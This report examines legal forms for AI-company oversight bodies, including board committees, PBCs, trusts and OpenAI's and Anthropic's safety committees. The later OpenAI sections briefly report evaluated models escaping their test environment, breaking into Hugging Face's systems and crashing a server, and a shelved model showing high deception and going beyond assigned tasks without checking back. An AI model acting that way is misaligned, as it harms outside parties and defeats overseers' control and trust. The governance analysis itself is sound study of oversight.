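# Legal forms for oversight bodies at AI companies

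## What the legal form of an oversight body decides

An oversight body at an AI company is a group that reviews the company's decisions, advises on them or blocks them in the interest of safety or the public. It might examine a new model before release or take reports from worried employees. Its legal form, meaning the kind of legal arrangement through which it exists, matters mainly when the company and the body disagree, because it determines whether the company may ignore the body, replace its members or shut it down.

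Companies can choose among four forms:

- A board committee is a group of the company's own directors to which the full board has delegated some of its powers.
- A separately incorporated entity is a company or nonprofit in its own right, which deals with the AI company from outside.
- A purpose trust is an arrangement in which trustees hold property for a stated purpose instead of for named people.
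- A body created by contract or charter has no separate legal existence, only an agreement behind it or a charter, the document that states its mandate and procedures.

Real arrangements can mix these legal forms. A trust that owns a company supports Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects company directors.

Four questions bring out how the forms differ:

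1. Who appoints and removes the members? A company that can replace the members at will can also change the body's decisions.
2. What makes a decision binding? Some bodies hold corporate power themselves, some have a contract, and many can only advise.
3. Who can go to court? A binding decision is worth little if nobody with an interest in enforcing it has the right to sue.
4. Who can change or end the body? The term for this is entrenchment: the difficulty of changing or abolishing an arrangement, measured by whose consent is required.

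The answers come from company law and trust law. Most large US AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's rules matter most.

### Who holds power in a Delaware corporation

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV*, a corporation's board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. The stockholders own the shares, and their main power is to choose the directors. By default, under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VII*, they vote once a year with one vote per share, and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. If the election is more than 30 days late, any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, to order one. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally also remove a director mid-term without cause. If the directors serve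 staggered terms, the stockholders need cause unless the company has arranged otherwise.

The certificate of incorporation, the founding document that the company files with the state, ranks highest among the company's own rules. It sets out the company's name, purpose and types of stock. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I* also lets founders add almost any rule about the powers of directors and stockholders that does not conflict with state law. The bylaws, the internal rulebook on matters such as meetings and officers, rank second and must be consistent with the certificate. Board resolutions, the decisions that directors adopt by vote, rank below both.

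The higher the layer, the more people have to agree to a change. A majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum can pass a resolution, and can ordinarily repeal it the same way. Stockholders can amend the bylaws, and so can directors if the certificate allows it. Most certificates do, according to H2O's *DGCL Sec. 109*, part of an open law casebook. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VIII*, the board must first propose any amendment to the certificate, and the holders of a majority of all outstanding voting stock must then approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. A certificate can also require a larger majority for a given step, and removing that requirement then takes the same larger majority.

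If an oversight body exists only by board resolution, the directors it checks can abolish it on their own. If the certificate of incorporation provides for the body, the directors also need the stockholders' approval. This protects the body better, but not if the board and the stockholders both want to abolish it.

As a rule, directors manage the company, but the certificate of incorporation may give some of the board's powers to other people, who then take on the matching duties. In principle, a company could use this exception to give an outside panel the final decision on releasing a model, and that decision would bind the company as a board decision does.

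### Classes of stock

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter V* allows a corporation to divide its stock into classes with full, limited or no votes, and with other special rights described in its certificate of incorporation. Those rights may depend on a decision by an outside person or body, provided that the certificate states how the decision affects them. For instance, a class of stock might gain votes once an independent panel finds that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

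More important for oversight, the certificate can let one class of stock elect some of the directors. Suppose a board has five seats and a special class elects three of them. Only the holders of that class can remove those three directors without cause, even if ordinary investors own 99 percent of the stock. If the board and the investors try to amend the certificate to take this right away, the holders of the special class vote separately and can block the change. A trust or a nonprofit with no claim on the profits can therefore control the board.

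### What directors owe, and to whom

Board members, whoever elected them, have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else. A corporation's directors owe it to the corporation and its stockholders. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, separates a duty of loyalty, which forbids directors to put their own interests first, from a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding. Delaware courts generally enforce the duty of care only in cases of gross negligence, and a company may exempt its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones.

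Courts also apply the business judgment rule. A judge will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted with due care and in good faith. Suppose an oversight body advises against releasing a model, and the directors read the advice, discuss it and release the model anyway. A court applying the rule would not ask whether they were right. Directors who follow the advice also have protection, because the Delaware Code shields those who rely in good faith on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Fiduciary duty will therefore seldom force a board to obey an advisory body, and it gives directors little reason to fear following the body's advice.

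### Public benefit corporations

Some companies change their directors' duties by organizing as a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. An AI company might name the safe development of AI as its public benefit.

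On paper this gives safety a legal standing it lacks in an ordinary corporation, but enforcement is much weaker than the duty itself. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV*, directors satisfy their fiduciary duties in balancing if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so a member of the public harmed by a reckless release could not sue them for balancing badly, though that person might have other claims.

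Only stockholders can bring that suit, so an oversight body that holds no stock cannot. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For a valuable company, listing greatly lowers the threshold. If a company has 100 million identical shares worth $1,000 each, the plaintiffs need two million shares, worth $2 billion, while it is private, but only 2,000 shares once it is listed.

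A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit, including the standards it used and how well it met them. The board picks those standards. The law does not require the company to publish the report or bring in an outside certifier, although the certificate or bylaws may.

PBC status lets directors consider a wider range of interests but doesn't add anyone to check how they weigh them, so it is not a form of oversight body.

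### Limited liability companies and trusts

An oversight body outside the corporation needs another legal form, such as a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners, called "members", govern it almost entirely by private agreement, and they need not be the people who sit on the oversight body. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act, Subchapter IV*, the members run the LLC by default, in proportion to their share of the profits. The agreement can appoint managers instead. A member or manager can delegate power to a committee and can make that delegation irrevocable.

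The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act, Subchapter XI* goes further and allows the agreement to remove fiduciary duties altogether. It cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten promise in every contract not to cheat the other side of what it bargained for. Under this statute, an agreement could make an oversight body nearly impossible to interfere with or let the owner dissolve it on a day's notice, so an outsider can't judge how well protected the body is just from knowing that it is an LLC.

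A trust, by contrast, is a relationship concerning property and has no stockholders or members. The settlor is the person or company that creates the trust and puts the first property into it. The trustee holds the property and must use it as the trust agreement requires. A person named as trustee may decline the role, and the Delaware Code's *Trusts, Subchapter III* provides a procedure for doing so in writing. In an ordinary trust, the trustee holds the property for the beneficiaries, who are named people or a definable group and can sue a trustee for misusing it.

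A trust can hold stock, and its trustees vote the shares. If the trustees disagree, the majority normally decides for all of them. A trust that holds the right class of stock can therefore elect directors. A purpose trust, however, has no beneficiaries to complain if the trustees neglect their task, so it needs an enforcer, a person entitled to go to court to make the trustees keep to the purpose. It also depends on special legal rules that ordinary trusts don't need.

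### The structures that Schuett, Reuel and Carlier propose

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lays out the options for building an oversight body at companies developing the most advanced AI. It defines an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote ethical behavior in an organization, and divides such boards into external and internal ones.

An external body is separate from the company and has a contract with it. It could be a nonprofit or a for-profit entity such as a PBC, with reviews done by its own directors or by people it hires. A simpler option is for the company to contract with the reviewers directly, without a separate entity. Schuett and colleagues expect an external body to be more independent, since the company's internal incentives affect the body's members less. The contract can also bind the company, which makes its commitment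 more credible, and the body could serve several AI companies and build up expertise. However, it may wait longer for information and understand the company's culture less well. Schuett and colleagues also expect few companies to accept an external body, because it would reduce the companies' power.

An internal body consists of employees, either in a permanent team or in a working group that meets alongside their main jobs. It gets information more easily and knows how the company works. But senior management or the directors can disband it at any time, and its members have less protection if they press unwelcome advice. Schuett and colleagues also think it is very difficult, if not impossible, to make its decisions legally binding.

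That last judgment holds for a committee of staff, but not for everything inside a company. A committee of directors can exercise the board's own powers, and the holders of a class of stock can choose the directors. Neither arrangement fits well into a division between contractors and employees. The paper doesn't mention letting an ethics board appoint directors until its closing suggestions for further research.

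Schuett and colleagues based their proposal on reasoning about the likely effects of each design and on examples from a handful of existing bodies. They did not measure whether companies with external bodies released safer systems, and they warn that no single design suits every company.

### Independence on paper and in practice

The paper is most useful on what happens after the documents are signed. Formal independence means that the law prevents the company from dismissing the body's members at will, gives the body's decisions legal force, and protects it against abolition. Independence in practice means that the members can and do act against the company's wishes. A body can have much of one and little of the other.

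A company that pays the body directly can threaten to stop, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as a trust that the company funds several years in advance. Reliable information is harder to secure than independent funding. An external body sees only what is public and what the company decides to share, and the company can withhold documents, delay them or bury the important page in a very long file. They advise cross-checking several sources, including internal auditors and trusted employees, though no legal form automatically provides those contacts.

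Procedural rules can have the same effect. If a body can meet only at the company's request, it cannot respond to an emergency. The paper suggests that the body choose its own later members, and that removing a member require both a special majority and a special reason, which can never be disagreement with the member's decisions. The company, or a committee it sets up, still makes the first appointments, and these can cause the whole project to fail. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council one week after announcing it, following protests over its appointments.

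Oversight bodies without binding powers can still publish their advice, and their members can resign, which may embarrass the company or unsettle its staff. Axon, which makes tasers and other police equipment, had an ethics board of eleven members. In 2022 the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine members publicly resigned. The resignations effectively ended the board. Later that year Axon announced a new advisory council to give feedback on a limited number of products.

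## Committees of the board of directors

A board committee is the easiest oversight body to set up. It needs no new entity, no stockholder vote and no filing with the state, and it can make binding decisions from its first day. The drawback is that the board can later dissolve it.

### How a board creates a committee

Under section 141(c) of Delaware's General Corporation Law (*§ 141. Board of directors*), a corporation's directors vote to create a committee and choose its members. A resolution or the bylaws set out the committee's powers. The vote needs only an ordinary majority at a board meeting, but corporations formed before July 1996 need a majority of the whole board unless they have opted into the newer rule.

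Every member of a board committee must be a director, and a committee can have as few as one member. The board may also name other directors as alternates to replace members who are absent or disqualified. A company that wants an outside scientist on its safety committee must therefore put that person on the board first.

The board can give the committee any of its powers, with two exceptions. The committee cannot approve, or recommend to the stockholders, a step that the law requires them to vote on, such as a merger or an amendment to the certificate of incorporation, though this ban does not cover electing or removing directors. It also cannot adopt, change or repeal bylaws. Neither exception covers the release of an AI model, so a board can delegate that decision completely.

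If a board of nine directors gives a three-member safety committee the power to approve or block releases, two directors can by default block a release on behalf of the whole company, because two members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides. The committee can also act without a meeting if all its members consent in writing, which is useful in an emergency.

### What the form provides

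Within its mandate, a committee exercises the board's authority. If it blocks a release, the company's managers have to obey, as they would the full board.

Members of a board committee have better access to information than an outside panel, because Delaware law entitles directors to inspect the corporation's books and records for purposes reasonably related to their position.

Directors owe the same fiduciary duties on a committee as on the full board. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on a committee's report, as it does those who rely on experts, so the other directors can accept a committee's finding that a model is unsafe without repeating the work. In an ordinary corporation, though, a committee that blocks a profitable product must be able to explain how blocking it serves the company, and harm to the public counts mainly when it would also hurt the company.

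### What the board can take back

None of this protects the committee from the board that created it. Under the California Corporations Code, committees "serve at the pleasure of the board". Section 141(c) has no such phrase, but the result is much the same, because the board can pass a new resolution to narrow the committee's mandate, replace its members, add enough new ones to outvote the old, or dissolve it. On the nine-member board, five directors make a quorum, and three of those five could pass such a resolution.

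The board cannot remove the committee's members from the board itself, since that power belongs to the stockholders. A director who loses a committee seat keeps a vote on the full board and the right to inspect records.

A committee is harder to remove if it is written into the certificate of incorporation, because the stockholders must then approve its removal. The certificate can also require a unanimous board vote to change the committee's mandate, or give certain directors extra votes, which count in committees too. In an existing company, though, only the board can propose amending the certificate to add these provisions, so the directors must agree to limit their own power.

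### Committees of managers

Many companies also have committees of employees, which have no standing in company law. Section 141(c) does not apply to them. They hold none of the board's power and have only the authority that the executives above them choose to give them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal group of this type. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee then makes the decision. The group's members may well understand the models better than any director does, but Altman can reject their advice, whereas a board committee with the right mandate can overrule him.

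### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee at first included both directors and employees who were not directors. When OpenAI (2024) announced it on May 28, 2024, four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. The other members were five employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The committee's task was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June after becoming a director.

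This committee had little independence, because the chief executive and several of his subordinates helped review their own work. Its membership also did not meet the requirements of section 141(c), which applies to nonprofits too unless their certificates provide otherwise. This caused no legal difficulty while the committee only gave advice.

OpenAI's board reorganized its safety committee in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. All four were directors. Altman left the committee. Morris (2024) noted in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that the committee, which had previously made recommendations, also gained the power to delay launches.

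OpenAI said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until the company had dealt with the safety concerns. This wording leaves unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed. The detailed terms are in a written consent that the directors adopted on September 15, 2024, which OpenAI had not published two years later.

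### The memorandum with California's attorney general

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stayed in the nonprofit. Under section 141(c) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a committee can exercise only the powers of the board that created it. The PBC has its own board, so the nonprofit's committee has no direct authority under that section over the PBC's decisions.

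A contract fills the gap. The nonprofit agreed to it in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27 in return for the attorney general's promise not to object to the reorganization. The memorandum's terms on the committee are:

- **Place and mandate.** The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the PBC. It keeps its authority from the September 2024 consent, which includes reviewing safety and security practices in developing and deploying models.
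- **Approval right.** The PBC and the nonprofit must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The attorney general must promptly receive the contract and any material amendments.
- **Power to halt releases.** The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
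- **Chair.** The chair must be a director of the nonprofit and not of the PBC. The chair can observe all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives the information that the board regularly gets, as well as anything further it gets on AI safety and security.
- **Duties.** The PBC's certificate of incorporation must require its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, and not the stockholders' financial interests. This also covers matters connected with the committee's decisions.
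- **Notice.** The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

Two of these terms correct weaknesses in this legal form. The chair needs the right to observe PBC board meetings because a director of the nonprofit cannot automatically attend them. The term on duties allows PBC directors to accept a costly delay on safety grounds without having to show that it will eventually benefit investors.

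### How a promise to a regulator protects a committee

Without the memorandum, the nonprofit's directors could dissolve the committee by an ordinary vote, and no outsider would have grounds to object. They could probably still pass a valid resolution to dissolve it today, but the nonprofit would then be breaking its agreement with the California attorney general, who supervises charities in the state. The attorney general could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides have accepted. The nonprofit cannot withdraw from the memorandum first, because ending it requires the written consent of both parties.

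This gives the committee an outside protector, which section 141(c) alone does not, but the protection has several gaps. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not expressly require the attorney general's consent. It also sets no minimum period for this notice, although the nonprofit must give at least 21 days' written notice of some other changes, such as a sale of control over the PBC. Amendments to the approval contract need only reach the attorney general "promptly", so the two OpenAI entities could sign one before sending it.

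The committee's members have less protection than the committee itself. The memorandum names Kolter as chair at the time of the reorganization but does not fix his term. The nonprofit's board could replace him with any of its directors who does not sit on the PBC's board. It could also change the other members without notice, as long as the committee's authority stayed the same.

Enforcement also depends on the attorney general. Only the attorney general's office and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum, so a dismissed committee member or a member of the public could not easily sue under it. A future attorney general might take less interest, or agree to end the arrangement.

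Delaware's attorney general obtained similar terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the office also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board. OpenAI would therefore have to deal with two regulators if it weakened the committee.

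### How the committee has used its power

The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's reorganization, quotes the transcript in its review of how well the company has kept its promises. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that many other times its requests for information or data before its final review had also caused a delay. He said that the company had not pushed back.

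The testimony shows that the committee has done more than approve what managers submitted. But it omits which models were late, for how long and why, so it cannot show whether the committee would prevail in a serious conflict. The approval contract is also unpublished, and outsiders do not know how OpenAI defines the "safety and security" actions it covers.

The committee faced a harder test in summer 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. It is not publicly known whether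 anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

A power to halt releases is little help against a model that causes harm before its release. The committee's mandate also covers development, but its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit has dedicated staff to help them oversee the PBC. The right to inspect records is most useful if members know what to look for; otherwise, the committee depends on managers to report problems.

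The overlap between the two boards is another weakness. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the PBC's board, so the other committee members were overseeing a company they helped to run. That month, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and to the committee. He attends the PBC's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so the nonprofit now has two directors who are not on the PBC's board, as Delaware required.

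### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. A manager, head of safety systems Saachi Jain, gave the public explanation. She said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that Jain described high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the assigned task without checking back.

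The committee's role in the decision, if any, is not publicly known. The Associated Press attributed the decision to the company and did not mention the committee. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argued that such decisions should not be left to a private company.

The committee may have demanded the delay, or it may have heard about a decision that managers had already made. Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee's questions may also have slowed the release without a formal order. The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model on safety grounds, but weak evidence about the committee. If managers made the decision alone, the case does not show what would happen if they wanted to release a model and the committee objected.

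### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. They are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive.

The authority of Anthropic's committee over releases is less clear than that of its counterpart at OpenAI. Stokel-Walker writes that Anthropic's prospectus for investors does not make it immediately clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to leave such decisions to the board. A committee has only the powers that a resolution or the bylaws give it, so it is hard to tell from its name whether it can block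 anything.

The board chooses the committee's members from among its elected directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors, currently four of seven, and the stockholders elect the others. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes in the stockholders' election. If all seven directors attend a meeting and the ordinary voting rule applies, four votes can change or dissolve the committee. The four directors elected by the trust could therefore protect the committee or dissolve it, even if the other three objected.

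### What a stock exchange requires

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, which made the company subject to the exchange's rules on boards. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent of management. It also requires independent directors to oversee executive pay and the nomination of new directors.

Nasdaq lets a "controlled company" skip these requirements, on the reasoning that a controlling owner will choose the board anyway. A company is controlled if one person, group or other company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. A company that uses the exemption must disclose this. It still needs an audit committee of independent directors to oversee the accounts, and its independent directors must still meet regularly without management.

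Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust controls its board. KSL reports that the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and corporate governance committee, which Nasdaq normally reserves for independent directors. This is odd because the trust is supposed to be independent of Anthropic's managers, yet its control of the board allows one of them to sit on this committee.

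Nasdaq requires listed companies to have an audit committee but not a safety committee. A listed company whose directors abolished its audit committee would break the exchange's rules and could be delisted. Anthropic's directors face no such penalty for abolishing the safety and risk committee.

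## Separately incorporated oversight entities

An oversight body set up as its own corporation or LLC is a separate legal person from the company it checks, unlike a board committee. It can therefore own shares, employ staff, sign contracts and sue.

A separate entity's powers to sign contracts, employ staff and hold its own money matter most in a dispute with the AI company. If the company has agreed by contract to give the entity its safety tests before each release and stops doing so, the entity can go to court. A committee of the company's own directors would have no contract to enforce. The company's managers also cannot dismiss the entity's staff, and money the company has already paid in belongs to the entity.

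Incorporation alone gives the entity no power over the AI company. The entity also needs a contract with the company or voting shares in it, and people in charge who are willing to use them. Its independence therefore depends on who controls it. If the AI company does, the company can tell the entity not to sue to enforce the contract.

### A subsidiary of the AI company

A subsidiary is a company that another company, its parent, controls. A parent that owns all the shares elects every director and can normally replace them at any time by signing a document, without holding a meeting. Members of an oversight body therefore have less protection in a wholly owned subsidiary than on a board committee, since directors who lose a committee seat still sit on the AI company's board. In *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a wholly owned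 subsidiary must manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's stockholders.

Dissolving a Delaware corporation normally requires a vote by a majority of its whole board, approval by the holders of a majority of the voting shares, and a certificate of dissolution filed with the state. The corporation then continues for at least three years to settle debts and lawsuits. Stockholders can skip the board vote if they all consent in writing, so a parent company that owns all of a subsidiary's stock can dissolve it alone. The parent can also merge the subsidiary into itself by a resolution of its own board, and neither route requires an outsider's consent.

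### How DeepMind sought independence from Google

DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, tried for years to become more than an ordinary subsidiary of Google. When Google bought it in 2014, the founders got the company to promise an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never published the names of the board's members.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had also proposed a separate legal structure, of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google did not agree, and DeepMind's leaders told staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. According to the Journal, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

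The founders had little bargaining power after the sale. Google owned the company and paid for its research, and in 2019 it waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. A new structure needed Google's consent and probably its money. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI laboratories, to form Google DeepMind. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the merged laboratory's mission of building AI responsibly "to benefit humanity", but Google DeepMind has no nonprofit parent or outside stockholder to hold it to that mission.

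### An LLC with an outside member

An AI company can form an LLC with an outside member to keep a financial interest in an oversight entity while giving up sole control. Suppose an AI company and a university set up an LLC to review new models. The AI company pays the costs and has a right to any money left over. The university has no financial interest, which Delaware law permits, but the LLC agreement requires the university's consent to remove a reviewer, amend the agreement or close the LLC.

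The agreement has to state that last right expressly. If an LLC agreement has no rule on amendments, Delaware law requires all members to approve them, which protects the university. The default rule on dissolution doesn't protect it, because members with more than two-thirds of the rights to profits can dissolve the LLC, and the AI company holds all of those rights. After such a vote, the LLC pays its debts, distributes what remains and files a certificate of cancellation with the state.

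Even with a well-drafted veto in place, a member or manager can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an LLC that can no longer reasonably operate as its agreement requires. An AI company might stop cooperating and then cite the resulting deadlock as grounds for dissolution, although a judge could refuse because the company caused the deadlock.

The veto is also only as independent as the member who holds it. A university that relies on the AI company for research grants may be slow to object. Meta addressed this by making a trust the owner of the LLC that administers its Oversight Board.

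### A nonprofit that chooses its own directors

Delaware nonprofits are usually nonstock corporations, which have no stockholders. They can have voting members but don't need them, and if there are none, the directors fill board vacancies themselves. An AI company that sets up and funds a nonprofit without voting members has no vote in what it does.

Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, explains that Delaware applies largely the same corporate law to nonprofits as to businesses, and that courts hold directors of both to the same standards. But a nonprofit has no stockholders who can vote out bad directors or sue them. The state's attorney general partly fills this gap. A charity serves the public or a large part of it, and ordinary members of the public generally cannot sue over how its directors run it, so the attorney general acts for them.

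By default, a majority of the directors in office can dissolve a nonprofit that has no voting members. They pass a resolution and file a certificate, and they do not need the consent of the company that founded the nonprofit. They cannot keep the property, because a tax-exempt charity must give its remaining property to another charitable or public purpose, and the attorney general can sue if they try to divert it. The form therefore protects an oversight body well against the AI company, but poorly against its own directors if they lose interest or come to side with the company.

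### A Danish enterprise foundation

Denmark's enterprise foundations address this last weakness with a permanent state supervisor. An enterprise foundation is a self-governing entity with no owners or members that runs a business or controls one through shares. The founder gives up the property permanently, and the founder's close circle cannot normally form a majority of the board. The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, supervises the foundation and can remove unfit board members.

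The board cannot close the foundation without the state's permission, which it will ordinarily get only if the foundation can no longer sensibly serve its purpose or has too little money to continue. Changing the purpose also requires official approval. The directors therefore have much less freedom to abandon their task than those of a Delaware nonprofit, but it is also harder to correct a purpose that the founder defined badly.

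The best-known example is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has about three-quarters of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk but only about 28 percent of its share capital. In October 2025 the foundation and the company's board disagreed about how many directors to replace. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over the company's board. A foundation can thus take control of a very large company in practice. But the foundation was trying to improve a struggling business, so the episode is weak evidence that a foundation would hold back a profitable product.

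An American AI company could not easily copy this model. US tax law generally bars a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. OpenAI's nonprofit avoids this limit because it counts as a public charity.

### OpenAI's nonprofit parent

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonstock corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money.

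Until 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit could direct the management of its subsidiary. The nonprofit's formal rights went further than those of almost any other oversight body at an AI company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) lists them: the mission ranked above profit in every decision, the nonprofit had a right to all profits above a cap on investors' returns, and OpenAI had reserved AGI technology for the nonprofit to govern. Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board.

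### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board had six members, including Altman, and four of them made the decision. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fortune (2023) reported that they gave no details and that the board's chair, Greg Brockman, did not know about the meeting. The directors removed Brockman as chair too, and he resigned from the company.

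The directors had the legal power to remove Sam Altman, and neither the staff nor the investors could vote to reverse the decision. But nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, also pushed to rehire Altman. The company would have been worth little without its staff, and the directors had no legal means to make them stay. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

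Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, thinks the board damaged its own cause. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors and leading researchers who cared about safety were gone, while Altman had stayed. On this view, an oversight body that uses an extreme power and loses is worse off than one that never used it.

The case is a less clear test of safety oversight. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman rather than concerns about AI safety. The directors were not trying to stop a particular model, and they were poorly informed. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the four directors, testified to a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.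 The board might have kept more support if it had had more information and a reason it could explain to staff, but nobody can know whether it would have won.

### How the attorneys general changed the 2025 recapitalization

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would keep shares and fund charitable work in areas such as health and education. Under ordinary corporate law, the nonprofit's own directors could have approved this change.

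The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because OpenAI's parent was a charity. Delaware's attorney general acts for the charity's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. California has authority over the charity because the charity holds assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and hired an independent financial adviser. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

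OpenAI's recapitalization, a reorganization of its ownership, took effect on October 28, 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's initial stake as 26 percent, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and investors and current and former employees held the other 47 percent. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

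Not For Private Gain considers the result much better than the 2024 proposal but weaker than the original structure. The mission now has absolute priority only in safety and security decisions. The profit cap and the Foundation's special right to govern AGI are gone.

### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

The Foundation's control comes from Class N stock, a special class of shares, and not from its 26 percent stake. This stock gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and the right to remove them at any time. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire financial stake and still control the board.

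Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its main assets
- issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other stock that votes on directors
- amend its certificate of incorporation or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock.

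Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds vote of the PBC's stockholders can also remove directors, although stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and the Foundation would still choose the replacements. If the Foundation votes a 26 percent stake against a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining votes must be in favor. That requirement would fall to two-thirds if the Foundation sold its shares, so a sale would weaken its control somewhat even if it kept the Class N stock.

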